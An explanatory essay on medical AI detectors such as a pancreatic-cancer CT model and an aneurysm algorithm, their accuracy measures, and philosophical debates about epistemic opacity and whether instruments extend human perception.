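# Relying on Patterns That Machines Detect and People Cannot See

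## What it means to rely on a pattern one cannot see

A detector is a computer model trained on examples to take in data, such as an image, and return a verdict or a score. Detectors exist for medical scans, photographs and recordings from scientific instruments, and some return correct verdicts about things that experts cannot see in the same data. Doctors and scientists who use such a detector rely on a pattern that seems to be in the data but that they cannot find themselves.

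In some cases of pancreatic cancer, a radiologist reads a patient's abdominal CT scan (a set of X-ray cross-sections) as normal, and the patient learns more than a year later that the pancreas has a tumour. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, gathered scans with this history from several hospitals and ran a detector, REDMOD, on them. REDMOD flagged 73% of the cancers in the test set, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis, compared with 38.9% for radiologists. A doctor who received one of those flags on the day of the scan would often have had a score, a pancreas that looked normal, and no way to tell by eye whether the flag was correct.

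### How people make and test a detector

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard procedure, supervised learning. Researchers collect examples that each pair an input x, such as a picture of an animal, with a label y, the animal's name. They choose a family of mathematical functions f_w whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers w, the weights. The function returns an output for each training example, and a loss function measures how far that output is from the label, commonly as the squared difference, (y − f_w(x))². An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and no one at any stage specifies which features of the picture the function should use.

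People train and score the detector against labels that they treat as ground truth, but those labels can be wrong. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, REDMOD's labels came from follow-up, with 219 scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer and 1,243 from controls who had gone at least three years without a diagnosis. If a control patient's cancer surfaced in the fourth year, the scan would still be labeled "no cancer", and a correct flag on it would count as a mistake.

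REDMOD departs from the textbook procedure by using its deep neural network (a function with many layers of simple weighted sums) only to outline the pancreas. Software then computes 968 numerical measurements of the outlined tissue, of which the team kept 40 that were closely associated with the labels and overlapped little with one another. Two simpler kinds of model, logistic regression and gradient boosting, turn those 40 numbers into a score. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum into a value between 0 and 1, while gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

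A function with enough adjustable weights can reproduce its training labels by fitting quirks in individual examples, and then fail on new ones. Researchers therefore hold out part of the data for testing. The REDMOD team trained on 969 scans and tested on the other 493. Stein and Raidl note that if the result is disappointing, researchers change the settings and train again. Each time they reuse the same test data, the test becomes a little less independent, so a reader would like to know how many attempts came before the published one.

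Held-out scans usually come from the same hospitals as the training scans, with the same machines and the same sort of patient. External validation tests the detector on scans from other places. Mukherjee and colleagues tested REDMOD on two outside groups of 539 and 80 people, all of them free of pancreatic cancer. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, reports that REDMOD correctly left about 81% and 87.5% of them unflagged. These results are useful evidence about false alarms elsewhere but not about how many cancers the detector would catch there, so the paper's description of REDMOD as "externally validated" applies to only half of its performance. BMJ Group also reports the researchers' caution that their patients were not an ethnically diverse group.

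*Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes larger tests of PANDA, a detector for CT scans taken without contrast dye. Its developers trained it on 3,208 patients, validated it on 6,239 from ten centres, and then ran it on the records of 20,530 consecutive patients. This last test was also retrospective, using scans whose outcomes were already on file, and according to the review, PANDA has not been shown to lead to earlier diagnosis or longer survival. Mayo Clinic, which developed REDMOD, has announced a prospective study of it, AI-PACED, that will follow patients at elevated risk.

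### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

A detector can miss a true case or raise a false alarm, and each kind of error requires its own measure. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

Suppose a detector gives six scans a score from 0 to 100. The two scans from people with the disease score 90 and 40. The four scans from healthy people score 60, 50, 20 and 10. If doctors act on any score above 80, they catch one of the two sick people (50% sensitivity) and wrongly flag none of the healthy ones (100% specificity). If they act on any score above 30, they catch both sick people (100% sensitivity) but wrongly flag two of the four healthy ones (50% specificity). The detector is the same in both cases, but the doctors' choice of threshold determines whether they miss more sick people or wrongly flag more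 healthy ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC in medical papers) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case. The six scans, two from sick people and four from healthy people, make 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one sick and one healthy person. The sick person who scored 90 is above all four healthy people and the one who scored 40 is above two, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

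REDMOD's AUROC was 0.82. The team set REDMOD's threshold using the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one and so gives equal weight to a percentage point of either. In the example above, the thresholds of 80 and 30 both score 0.5 on it, though few patients would be indifferent between them. At REDMOD's default threshold, the sensitivity was 73.0% and the specificity was 81.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity is wide, from 60.0% to 78.7%, and the test set held only 63 cancers.

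These figures don't show how likely someone with a flagged scan is to have the disease, which is what a patient most wants to know. That also depends on how common the disease is among the people scanned. With 63 cancers among 493 scans, REDMOD's rates amount to about 46 correct flags and 81 false ones, so a little more than one flag in three was right. Among 10,000 people of whom 100 have the cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 73 correct flags and about 1,870 false ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be right. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, acknowledges in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that the test set contained more cancer than a real high-risk clinic would see, and that nobody has yet tested REDMOD at the real rate.

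### Verdict, pattern and link

All of these numbers concern whether the detector is right. Someone who has to act on a flag may also want to know what in the scan produced it and what that has to do with cancer. In this section, the verdict is the detector's conclusion, such as that a patient has pancreatic cancer. The pattern is whatever in the data led to the verdict, and the link is the reason that pattern goes with that disease.

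A person checks a pattern directly by looking at the same data as the detector and seeing the pattern there, and indirectly by testing the detector in any other way, such as waiting to find out who falls ill. How much people can check, and in which way, varies a good deal from case to case.

| Case | Can people check the verdict? | Can they find the pattern? | Do they know the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
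| An aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall) that a radiologist overlooked | Yes, by looking again | Yes, in the same look | Yes: the bulge is the aneurysm |
| A patient's sex, from a photograph of the retina | Yes, from the patient's records | Not by ordinary inspection of the photograph | No settled explanation |
| A pancreatic cancer not yet visible on CT | By waiting, or by further tests | Not by eye; partly, as measurements of texture | A hypothesis: early changes in the tissue |
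| An image of a black hole, computed from radio signals | Not by any independent look | Not by eye in the raw signals, though experts can inspect the calculation | Yes: the physics of radio waves supplies it |

The aneurysm detector only directs a radiologist's attention to something she could have found alone. Predicting sex from the retina is stranger, because the answer is very easy to check but the pattern behind it stays obscure. The black hole image is nearly the reverse. Physicists know very well why signals from widely separated telescopes carry information about the shape of their source, but they have no other picture of the black hole to compare with the computed one. This is a related case more than a detector in the strict sense, since not every method of computing the image involves training.

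Published claims sometimes conflate the pattern with the link. Mukherjee and colleagues call REDMOD "mechanistically grounded" and support this by tracing most of its predictive power to textures that appear when software filters the scan at several scales. That is a finding about the pattern. They interpret the textures as signs of disruptions in tissue architecture too fine for the eye to see. This may well be correct, but it is a hypothesis about the link, and comparing which textures predict best does not test it.

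### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers have mostly approached these matters through the notion of epistemic opacity. Beisbart (2021) traces their preoccupation with it to Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who studied computer simulation. In *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys (2004) compared computational methods to scientific instruments. Instruments have widened people's access to the empirical world, and computation has widened their ability to model it mathematically. These gains come with a loss of transparency. For Humphreys, a process is transparent to a person when she can break the path from input to output into steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the others. Simulations can rarely be broken down in this way.

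*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the definition of epistemic opacity that later writers quote. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

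Taken literally, the definition treats someone who does not know one relevant element in a thousand the same as someone who knows none of them. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree that depends on the person and the time. A process may be more opaque to one person than to another, or opaque to a student now and clear to her in a year. Essential opacity then marks the limit beyond which further study will not help. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the focus on people's shortcomings, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from a person's limits nor varies with them.

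*Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* applies Humphreys's definition to trained models. An algorithm sets the weights automatically, and there are too many for anyone to monitor, so it is extremely hard to tell which patterns a model uses. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns the finished function encodes, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how training arrived at that function. Learning opacity persists even for designers with full access to the training process, so it is not a result of secrecy. Prediction opacity is the pressing problem for a doctor with a flagged scan.

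There is a further difficulty that the 2009 definition does not bring out well. A patient person could check any single multiplication inside a neural network and still have no idea what the product stood for. Humphreys treated this under the heading of representational opacity, a term that he and Ramón Alvarado used in 2017 and that he took up again in a chapter of 2021. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs the idea. It covers both how a network builds its representations and what they represent, and it rests on two properties of them:

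- They are implicit. A person would need some inference or transformation to work out what a representation refers to, and often nobody knows which one.
- They are distributed. Many nodes of the network together represent one feature, and each node takes part in representing many features. In a traditional scientific model, most variables stand for one identifiable thing apiece.

In Ratti's example from psychiatry, a psychiatrist who helps build a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as an input, and every colleague would know what that number meant. A network that constructs its own features from the pixels of a brain scan may produce quantities that predict just as well but that the psychiatrist has no term for. Humphreys allowed that some of these quantities might refer to real aspects of the world that people cannot interpret.

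Ratti thinks Humphreys made too much of this. He concedes that biologists in cancer genomics cannot turn a large opaque model into an explanation of how a cancer works, because they cannot match its parts to biological entities and processes. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular classes, they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. He adds that people choose the data, the labels and the measure of success, so much of any such system reflects human judgement even if its inner workings are obscure. These points make a good case for checking the verdict indirectly, but they do little to answer Humphreys on the pattern or the link.

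### Following a calculation and seeing a pattern

Being unable to follow the calculation is a different failure from being unable to see the pattern. The two are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other.

A person could check every step of REDMOD's calculation and still be unable to see the pattern it detects. Given the outline of the pancreas, the formulas and a great deal of time, she could compute the 40 measurements, form the weighted sum in the logistic regression and work through the decision trees one by one to reach the score. When she looked back at the scan, she might well see a normal pancreas. The calculation also would not have told her why that texture should precede a tumour.

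People can sometimes see a pattern that a machine has found even though they cannot retrace how the machine found it. For example, a neural network marks a spot on a scan, and the radiologist looks there and finds an aneurysm she had overlooked. No one can retrace how the network's weights led to that spot, but once she has seen the aneurysm, she has little reason to care. She also could not list the steps by which her own visual system separates a bulge in an artery from its surroundings, and nobody holds this against her.

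Humphreys used the term "anthropocentric predicament" for the general situation in which people must now understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. With detectors, the predicament has two parts, and the first concerns belief. A doctor, a patient or a scientist needs to know what they are justified in believing from a verdict when they cannot see the pattern behind it, and which indirect checks would justify them in believing more. Humphreys noted that philosophers had long disagreed over a similar question about instruments, namely whether a user has to know what happens between input and output to know that the display shows something real.

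The other half is about human understanding, which means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it and to say what would happen if things were different. A detector might be right for decades without giving anyone that understanding. Or researchers might take its success as a sign that there is something in the data to look for, and eventually find both the pattern and the link. Ratti sees some pressure against this better outcome in cancer genomics, where biologists who use the models are pushed to put prediction and classification, which the models do well, ahead of explaining how the disease works.

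## Ways in which a pattern can lie beyond human perception

Whether people could ever find the pattern behind a detector's verdict depends partly on why they cannot see it now. "Invisible to humans" can mean at least four things:

- People overlook the pattern, but see it plainly once someone points it out.
- The eye and brain respond to the pattern, but the person is not aware of it.
- The pattern is clear enough to see, but nobody has learned to look for it.
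- The pattern is too faint, or too thinly spread across the image, for human vision to pick up at all.

A doctor can find an overlooked pattern by looking again, and training might help with one that nobody has learned to recognize. If a pattern is too faint to see, people have to rely on the detector or amplify the signal it responds to.

### Overlooked patterns

Aneurysms on brain scans are a good example of something people overlook. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, ran an algorithm from the company Aidoc on 3,856 CT angiograms (CT scans taken with a dye that makes blood vessels stand out). Their results appeared in September 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* explains that radiologists read the scans for patient care as usual, without seeing the algorithm's alerts. Where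 the radiologists and the algorithm disagreed, specialist neuroradiologists reviewed the scan to decide which was right.

The algorithm flagged 101 aneurysms that were absent from the radiologists' reports. The specialists confirmed 55 of these and rejected 46. The radiologists had found 30 aneurysms that the algorithm missed. The published percentages imply that both had found about 110 others, which makes 195 known aneurysms. The algorithm caught 165 of them (84.6%) and the radiologists 140 (71.8%). But when the radiologists reported an aneurysm, they were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the algorithm. The specialists reviewed only the disagreements, so these figures leave out any aneurysm that both sides missed, and both detection rates are probably a little too high.

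The specialists could check each of the 101 findings directly, so a false alarm led only to a second look. Whether those second looks are worthwhile depends on the patients. Among hospital inpatients, the algorithm added 18 aneurysms and seven false alarms, while among outpatients it added only four aneurysms and more false alarms than aneurysms. Many of the extra aneurysms were very small, so some may not have been plain even once pointed out. A specialist who knows there is a disagreement to settle also has an easier job than a radiologist working through a day's scans.

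Radiologists can overlook large things too, if they are looking for something else. Radiology Today describes experiments in which Williams and her colleagues asked radiologists to search for lung nodules, which are small growths that can be cancerous. Many missed a large breast mass and enlarged lymph nodes in the same images. Radiologists who were asked to look for those abnormalities found them easily. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* identified five radiology papers on it, some of which used a cartoon gorilla as the unexpected object. The review also notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to notice another.

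People can look directly at a pattern and still miss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work by Kundel and Nodine that tracked radiologists' gaze as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, the radiologist looked at or near it for less than 600 milliseconds, which Kundel and Nodine took to mean that the radiologist had failed to pick it out from the background. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked for longer but still did not report it, and Kundel and Nodine classed these as mistakes of judgement about something the radiologist had recognised. However, the 600-millisecond cutoff is a convention, and looking at a nodule for longer doesn't prove that the radiologist recognised it.

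### Patterns that the eye registers without awareness

A radiologist who looks straight at a nodule and reports nothing may still have reacted to it. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, tested this by tracking the eyes of six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical background. Each participant searched 18 chest CT scans, nine normal and nine containing a total of 16 nodules. To find out what the radiologists had consciously considered, the team asked them to left-click each nodule and right-click any spot they had thought about calling one, according to Radiology Business.

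The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average. They looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 for the same locations on normal scans, and their pupils were about 7% larger. Pupils widen with arousal, so the team concluded that the radiologists' visual systems had detected nodules that the radiologists themselves had not. The untrained participants showed no significant difference on either measure.

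This is suggestive, but the study was small and the pupil data are too noisy to support much. When the radiologists looked at missed nodules, their pupils covered 97 more pixels of the camera image than when they looked at normal tissue. The untrained participants' pupils covered 288 fewer, a difference about three times as large that was still not statistically significant. The reported tests also treat each group separately. To show that radiological training produces the effect, the team would have to show that the radiologists' extra 53 milliseconds of looking was reliably more than the untrained participants' extra 17.

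Diagnostic Imaging's *Medical Students vs Radiologists in Lung Nodule Detection* covers an earlier comparison of 12 radiologists with 12 first-year medical students, presented at a conference in 2016. Only the radiologists showed unconscious detection. Both comparisons used nine normal and nine abnormal scans with 16 nodules, and data collection for the 2025 paper began in 2014. The two may therefore overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

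DiGirolamo has since turned to pigeons, because he thinks their visual system works much like the unconscious part of human vision. According to Popular Science, he and his colleagues trained six of them on short videos of CT scans. Half the birds got food for picking out scans with nodules and half for picking out clean ones. The birds could then sort scans they had never seen. They also picked out emphysema, in which the air sacs of the lungs are damaged, and ground-glass nodules, hazy patches that can be an early sign of cancer, although they had not trained on either condition. To people, neither looks anything like an ordinary nodule. DiGirolamo infers that all three conditions share some visual sign, and suggests that radiologists' brains may register it too.

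Pigeons have learned surprisingly difficult visual tasks. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers* lists earlier experiments in which they detected misshapen drug capsules and told Monets from Picassos. But a pigeon may succeed by using a cue that people do not use or that has nothing to do with disease. In *Categorization of echocardiograms by humans and pigeons*, pigeons learned to classify heart ultrasound videos that had markings added by software, but they failed on videos without the markings. Human participants could classify both kinds. The researchers concluded that the pigeons had relied on the markings and had probably not formed a medical concept like the human one.

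DiGirolamo aims to record how radiologists' eyes respond to scans they call normal, and to train AI models on those recordings. If this works, the models will only need to flag patterns that the radiologists' own visual systems have already detected.

### Patterns that nobody has learned to see

People with no medical training miss most of what a radiologist would notice in a chest scan, even if their eyesight is just as good. Experts may likewise miss patterns that no one has taught them to see. For example, ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex by looking at a photograph of the retina, but this could be because they have little reason to practise it.

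Learning a pattern of this kind requires feedback. The learner has to see many examples, guess, find out the answer each time, and then try new examples without help. DiGirolamo's pigeons were trained this way on lung scans. A radiologist gets much less feedback on early pancreatic cancer. If she reads a pancreas as normal and the patient falls ill 16 months later, she may never find out. She could read thousands of abdominal scans and still have little chance to learn how a pancreas looks a year or two before a tumour appears.

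### Patterns too faint or too spread out to see

REDMOD, Mayo Clinic's pancreatic cancer detector, is the best candidate here for a detector that uses something human vision cannot pick up. Its developers distinguish visually occult cancers from missed ones, according to GI & Hepatology News. A missed cancer appears on the scan as a mass that the radiologist should have seen, whereas experts find no mass in a visually occult case even when they look again. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that the developers therefore had no mass to outline when they trained the model, so they had it assess the whole pancreas.

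Most of REDMOD's 40 measurements are texture features, which describe how the light and dark points in an image are arranged. For example, in one patch of a scan, four pixels by four, every row might have the brightness values 40, 40, 60, 60, while in another patch of the same size every row has 40, 60, 40, 60. Both patches have an average brightness of 50 and eight pixels of each value, but they differ in contrast, a standard texture feature equal to the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels. Along the rows of the first patch, one neighbouring pair in three differs, by 20, so the contrast is 400/3, or about 133. In the second patch every pair differs by 20, so the contrast is 400.

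Software can also use wavelet filters to separate fine texture from coarse. The simplest filter replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average and half their difference, then repeats this on the averages.

| Row of pixels | Half-differences, first round | Averages, first round | Half-difference, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 60, 60 | 0, 0 | 40, 60 | 10 |
| 40, 60, 40, 60 | 10, 10 | 50, 50 | 0 |

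The second row of pixels varies only at the finest scale, and this variation shows up in the first round. The first row's variation is coarser and shows up only in the second round. Real filters are more elaborate but use the same idea. According to The ASCO Post, 90% of REDMOD's features came from wavelet-filtered images. Features from the filtered images gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for those from unfiltered images.

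A computer can also average over a whole organ, such as the pancreas, to detect a change too small to see. Suppose random noise makes the brightness of each pixel vary by about 15 units, and early disease raises every pixel by one unit. Nobody could see that rise at any single spot. But the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent measurements, so over 10,000 pixels it falls to 15/100, or 0.15 units, and the one-unit rise is nearly seven times as large. The gain is smaller in a real scan because the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated. Healthy pancreases also differ from one another, and averaging within one patient cannot remove that variation.

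The ASCO Post also reports that REDMOD's sensitivity was 75% for scans taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis, 75% for 12 to 24 months, and 68% for more than 24 months. The radiologists' sensitivity was 23% in that last group. These subgroups are small. BMJ Group reports that only 56 of the 219 cancer scans in the whole study, including training and test sets, were taken more than two years before diagnosis.

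REDMOD's sensitivity changes little as diagnosis approaches, which is a little odd if it responds to a growing tumour. Ajit Goenka of the REDMOD team gives a possible reason in Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*, which is that pancreatic cancer starts to develop 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so the relevant changes might be present in all these scans. But the figures also fit the possibility that REDMOD is detecting a risk factor. The texture might indicate a pancreas that is more likely to develop cancer later, for instance because of long-standing damage.

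The team also ran REDMOD on scans of the same patients taken some months earlier and got the same result for 90 to 92% of them. This suggests that REDMOD's results don't depend on the peculiarities of a single scan. It is weaker evidence that the changes reliably indicate later disease, which is how BMJ Group interprets it, because a detector that responded to some harmless, permanent feature of a patient's anatomy would give the same result just as often.

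Other work gives some independent evidence of a signal in the texture. *Advancements in Radiomics-Based AI for Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma* describes a 2022 model by Qureshi and colleagues that reached 86% accuracy on 108 scans from healthy people, people not yet diagnosed and people with diagnosed cancer. Qureshi's team warned that with so few scans, the model may have fitted quirks of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues had an earlier model with an AUROC of 0.98, according to *Personalized Medical Approach in Gastrointestinal Surgical Oncology*. REDMOD's 0.82 comes from a data set they assembled to resemble clinical practice more closely, so it is probably nearer to what a hospital could expect.

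The radiologists' own results suggest that the early signs are not wholly invisible. In the comparison with REDMOD, two radiologists flagged 38.9% of the cancers on scans that had originally been read as normal. Their average specificity was 92.2%, Live Science reports, so they wrongly flagged only 7.8% of the healthy patients. If they had been guessing, the two rates would have been about equal. They evidently saw something in many of these scans, though perhaps not what REDMOD measures.

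Some of the warning may also lie in structures that radiologists already know. *Predicting Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma Occurrence Up to 10 Years in Advance* reports better predictions after adding measurements of the main pancreatic duct, which is visible on some CT scans. If doctors could learn to recognise the relevant changes in the duct, they would be missing that part of the pattern only because they had not yet learned it.

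### What makes a comparison with experts fair

REDMOD had higher sensitivity than the radiologists, 73% against 38.9%, but it also flagged far more healthy patients. Some of its advantage comes from that, so the sensitivity figures are misleading on their own.

| In the test set (63 cancers, 430 controls) | REDMOD | Radiologists, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Specificity | 81.1% | 92.2% |
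| Cancers flagged | about 46 | about 25 |
| Healthy patients flagged | about 81 | about 34 |
| Share of flags that were correct | about 36% | about 42% |

REDMOD caught about 21 more cancers than the average radiologist and raised about 47 more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people who get false alarms. These figures also don't show whether REDMOD or the radiologists are better at distinguishing cancer cases from the rest, because the radiologists might have caught more cancers if they had flagged scans as readily as REDMOD did.

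By a rough calculation, if the radiologists had flagged extra scans at random until their false alarm rate matched REDMOD's 18.9%, they would have caught about 46% of the cancers, and they would presumably do better than random. If the evidence in healthy and diseased cases follows two bell curves of equal width, as perception researchers often assume, they would have caught about 60% at that false alarm rate. REDMOD's lead would then be about 13 percentage points instead of 34, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity goes down to 60.0%. So REDMOD probably did better than these two radiologists at this task, but Goenka's description of its sensitivity as nearly twice that of experts makes the difference in ability sound larger than the evidence supports.

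Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the experts for graded scores and comparing AUROCs. PANORAMA, a benchmark for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken with contrast dye, did so with 68 radiologists from 12 countries. The AI system scored 0.92 and the radiologists 0.88, a difference that is much easier to interpret than a doubled detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* reports that the system also produced fewer false positives and met a standard for superiority that the organisers had set in advance. Radiology Business' *AI spots more pancreatic cancer than radiologists* reports that 32% of the 3,340 scans in the analysis were positive.

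The choice of experts also matters. BMJ Group calls the REDMOD study's radiologists experienced, while Hall calls them early-career and notes that they had finished residency, their general specialist training, three years earlier. Both descriptions are defensible, but two radiologists are too few to represent the profession.

The choice of scans also favours the detector. Every cancer in REDMOD's data was on a scan that a radiologist had read as normal. This is a sensible way to test whether such scans contain a signal, but it excludes the cancers that radiologists catch the first time, including any that REDMOD would have missed. The Northwell team used everyday scans, so they could count the 30 aneurysms that only the radiologists found.

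A detector that catches more cases but raises more false alarms may still be useful as a second reader. Yamaguchi and colleagues recommended this role for their pancreatic cancer models, which had the same trade-off, according to AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT*. Unlike with the aneurysm algorithm, a second look may not settle a disagreement with REDMOD. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that a flag could lead to closer surveillance, molecular imaging or an internal ultrasound with a tissue sample, but that nobody has yet defined how to settle doubtful cases.

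### Testing whether people can learn the pattern

Researchers can find out by experiment why people fail to see a pattern. They can first mark the relevant part of the image. If experts then see the pattern at once, they had overlooked it. If not, the researchers can train them on labelled examples with feedback and test them on new images without marks or labels. A group that improves more than an untrained group has learned to see something that was visible all along. The final test has to leave out marks and labels because people may depend on them, like the pigeons that failed when the markings disappeared from the heart videos.

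People who don't improve in this way may still be registering the pattern. Researchers can track their gaze and pupils, or show them pairs of scans, one healthy and one diseased, and make them pick the diseased one. Someone who insists that she sees no difference but picks correctly 60% of the time, over several hundred pairs, is responding to something. If a person does no better than chance even on this test, the pattern is probably too faint or too spread out for them to detect, though the training may have been too short or the teaching poor.

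The first step is difficult with REDMOD, which scores the whole pancreas and so gives no particular spot to mark. But researchers could give radiologists several hundred of these scans, along with what later happened to each patient, and measure whether the radiologists' AUROC on new scans went up. The published comparison tested REDMOD against two radiologists' existing skill, so it doesn't show how much they could improve. Researchers could also show radiologists the wavelet-filtered images that supplied most of REDMOD's features. If radiologists could learn to recognise early cancer in the filtered images but not in the originals, then people could see the pattern, but only with the help of a fairly simple filter.

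## Whether a detector extends human perception and thought

A radiologist who learned to spot early cancer in wavelet-filtered scans would be seeing it with the help of an instrument, much as a biologist sees a cell with the help of a microscope. It is tempting to say the same about a detector that reads the scan by itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. An instrument that reliably carries information about something the senses miss extends human perception.
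2. A detector that has passed proper tests reliably carries such information.
3. So the detector extends human perception.

If this is right, a doctor who accepts a flag from REDMOD is roughly like someone who accepts what she sees through her glasses. It would then be as odd to ask the doctor to find the pattern herself as to ask someone to take off her glasses to check what she saw.

### How instruments extend the senses

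Humphreys, who compared computational methods to scientific instruments, distinguished three ways in which instruments extend human perception. Extrapolation increases the range of an existing sense, as a telescope does for eyesight. Conversion makes something that one sense could detect available to another, as when a sonar display turns echoes into a picture. Augmentation gives access to something that no human sense can detect, as a compass does for magnetic fields.

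A CT scanner is a clear case of augmentation, because nobody can sense how strongly a pancreas absorbs X-rays, and the scanner turns this into shades of grey that people can see. REDMOD is harder to classify, but it is probably closer to a compass than to a telescope. It resembles extrapolation in that it starts from an image people can already see and measures differences in brightness that are too fine or too spread out for the eye. However, it gives its user a score, while a telescope gives its user more to look at. Few people would say that a hiker who reads north from a compass dial perceives the earth's magnetic field.

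The first step of the argument is too generous in any case, because perception must require more than reliable information. If a neighbour phones whenever it rains in the next valley and is never wrong, her calls reliably carry information about something the listener's senses miss. The listener learns that it is raining there but does not perceive the rain. Philosophers who disagree about microscopes also disagree about what else perception requires.

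### Van Fraassen's limit on observation

In 1962 the philosopher Grover Maxwell argued that there is a continuum from looking through a window pane to looking through glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one. If so, there is no natural point at which seeing stops and inferring begins. Bas van Fraassen rejects this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims only at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that what they say about observable things is true, and that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

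For van Fraassen, observing means perceiving without instruments, and a thing is observable if people could perceive it that way in some circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because someone who travelled there could see them, but a blood platelet is not, because nobody can shrink enough to see it.

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, suggests treating a microscope as an engine that makes new things to look at, rather than as a window. He compares its images to rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations. Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, but two people standing in different places see it in different parts of the sky, so there is no single coloured arch that both are seeing. Some public hallucinations, such as a tree's reflection in water, do picture something real. Feser (2026) reads van Fraassen as putting microscope images in this group,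 though the 2001 paper leaves open whether they picture anything.

Van Fraassen is cautious because someone who sees a tree's reflection can also look at the tree and work out how the two correspond. A biologist who takes a microscope image to be a picture of a single-celled animal has to assume that the two correspond in a similar way, because she can't look at the animal separately.

This test gives different results for what a detector predicts and what it responds to. A patient's sex is observable in van Fraassen's sense, and so is a tumour large enough for a surgeon to see. People can compare verdicts about these with the facts, as they can compare the reflection with the tree. But the tissue disturbances that REDMOD's developers believe cause the textures it detects are too small to see. Van Fraassen could therefore accept REDMOD as a predictor of later tumours and stay agnostic about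 what it responds to. A doctor who knows nothing about REDMOD except its error rates is in much the same position. That position is sensible, but it does not help the argument from instruments, because van Fraassen thinks that no instrument extends observation.

There are reasons to doubt that van Fraassen puts the limit in the right place. He has argued against the view that science aims only to be right about what people have observed so far. On that view, scientists would have no motive to make new observations, because a theory that fit the existing ones would already meet the aim, and new ones could only make it fail. Dellsén argues in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that van Fraassen's own view faces a very similar objection when it is applied to augmented observation. Scientists go to great trouble to build instruments that detect what the eye cannot, and an account of science's aims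 should explain why.

### Hacking's case for microscopes

Hacking argues in *Microscopes* that people really see with microscopes. He relies more on what microscopists do than on theory. A beginner sees very little, and learns to see by dissecting specimens under the lens, or by injecting fluid into a cell and watching the needle break through the cell wall.

He also describes an experiment by his mentor, Richard Skaer, on dense bodies, which are small dots that show up in blood platelets under an electron microscope. Skaer expected to prove that the microscope was creating them. He mounted slices of platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures. The two microscopes rely on unrelated physical processes, and Hacking thinks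 it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

Manufacturers draw the grid and its letters large in ink, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. People can then see those letters through almost any microscope, so it is very hard to maintain that microscopes show nothing real.

Toon (2014), in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, points out that critics think Hacking's argument from coincidence is an inference to the best explanation, a form of reasoning that van Fraassen rejects. Hacking denies that he is offering an explanation at all, but the critics seem to be right. The argument is still strong for anyone who accepts such inferences elsewhere, and comparing independent instruments is also a useful way to check a detector.

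What Hacking means by seeing with an instrument creates a problem for detectors. He requires a chain of physical events that starts with some kind of wave meeting the object and ends in an image. The image must also be a good map, which means that its parts have essentially the same spatial relations as the parts of the object. This standard is liberal enough that he says a pilot sees the terrain on a windscreen display, even though a computer has digitised it, compressed the distances and stretched the heights.

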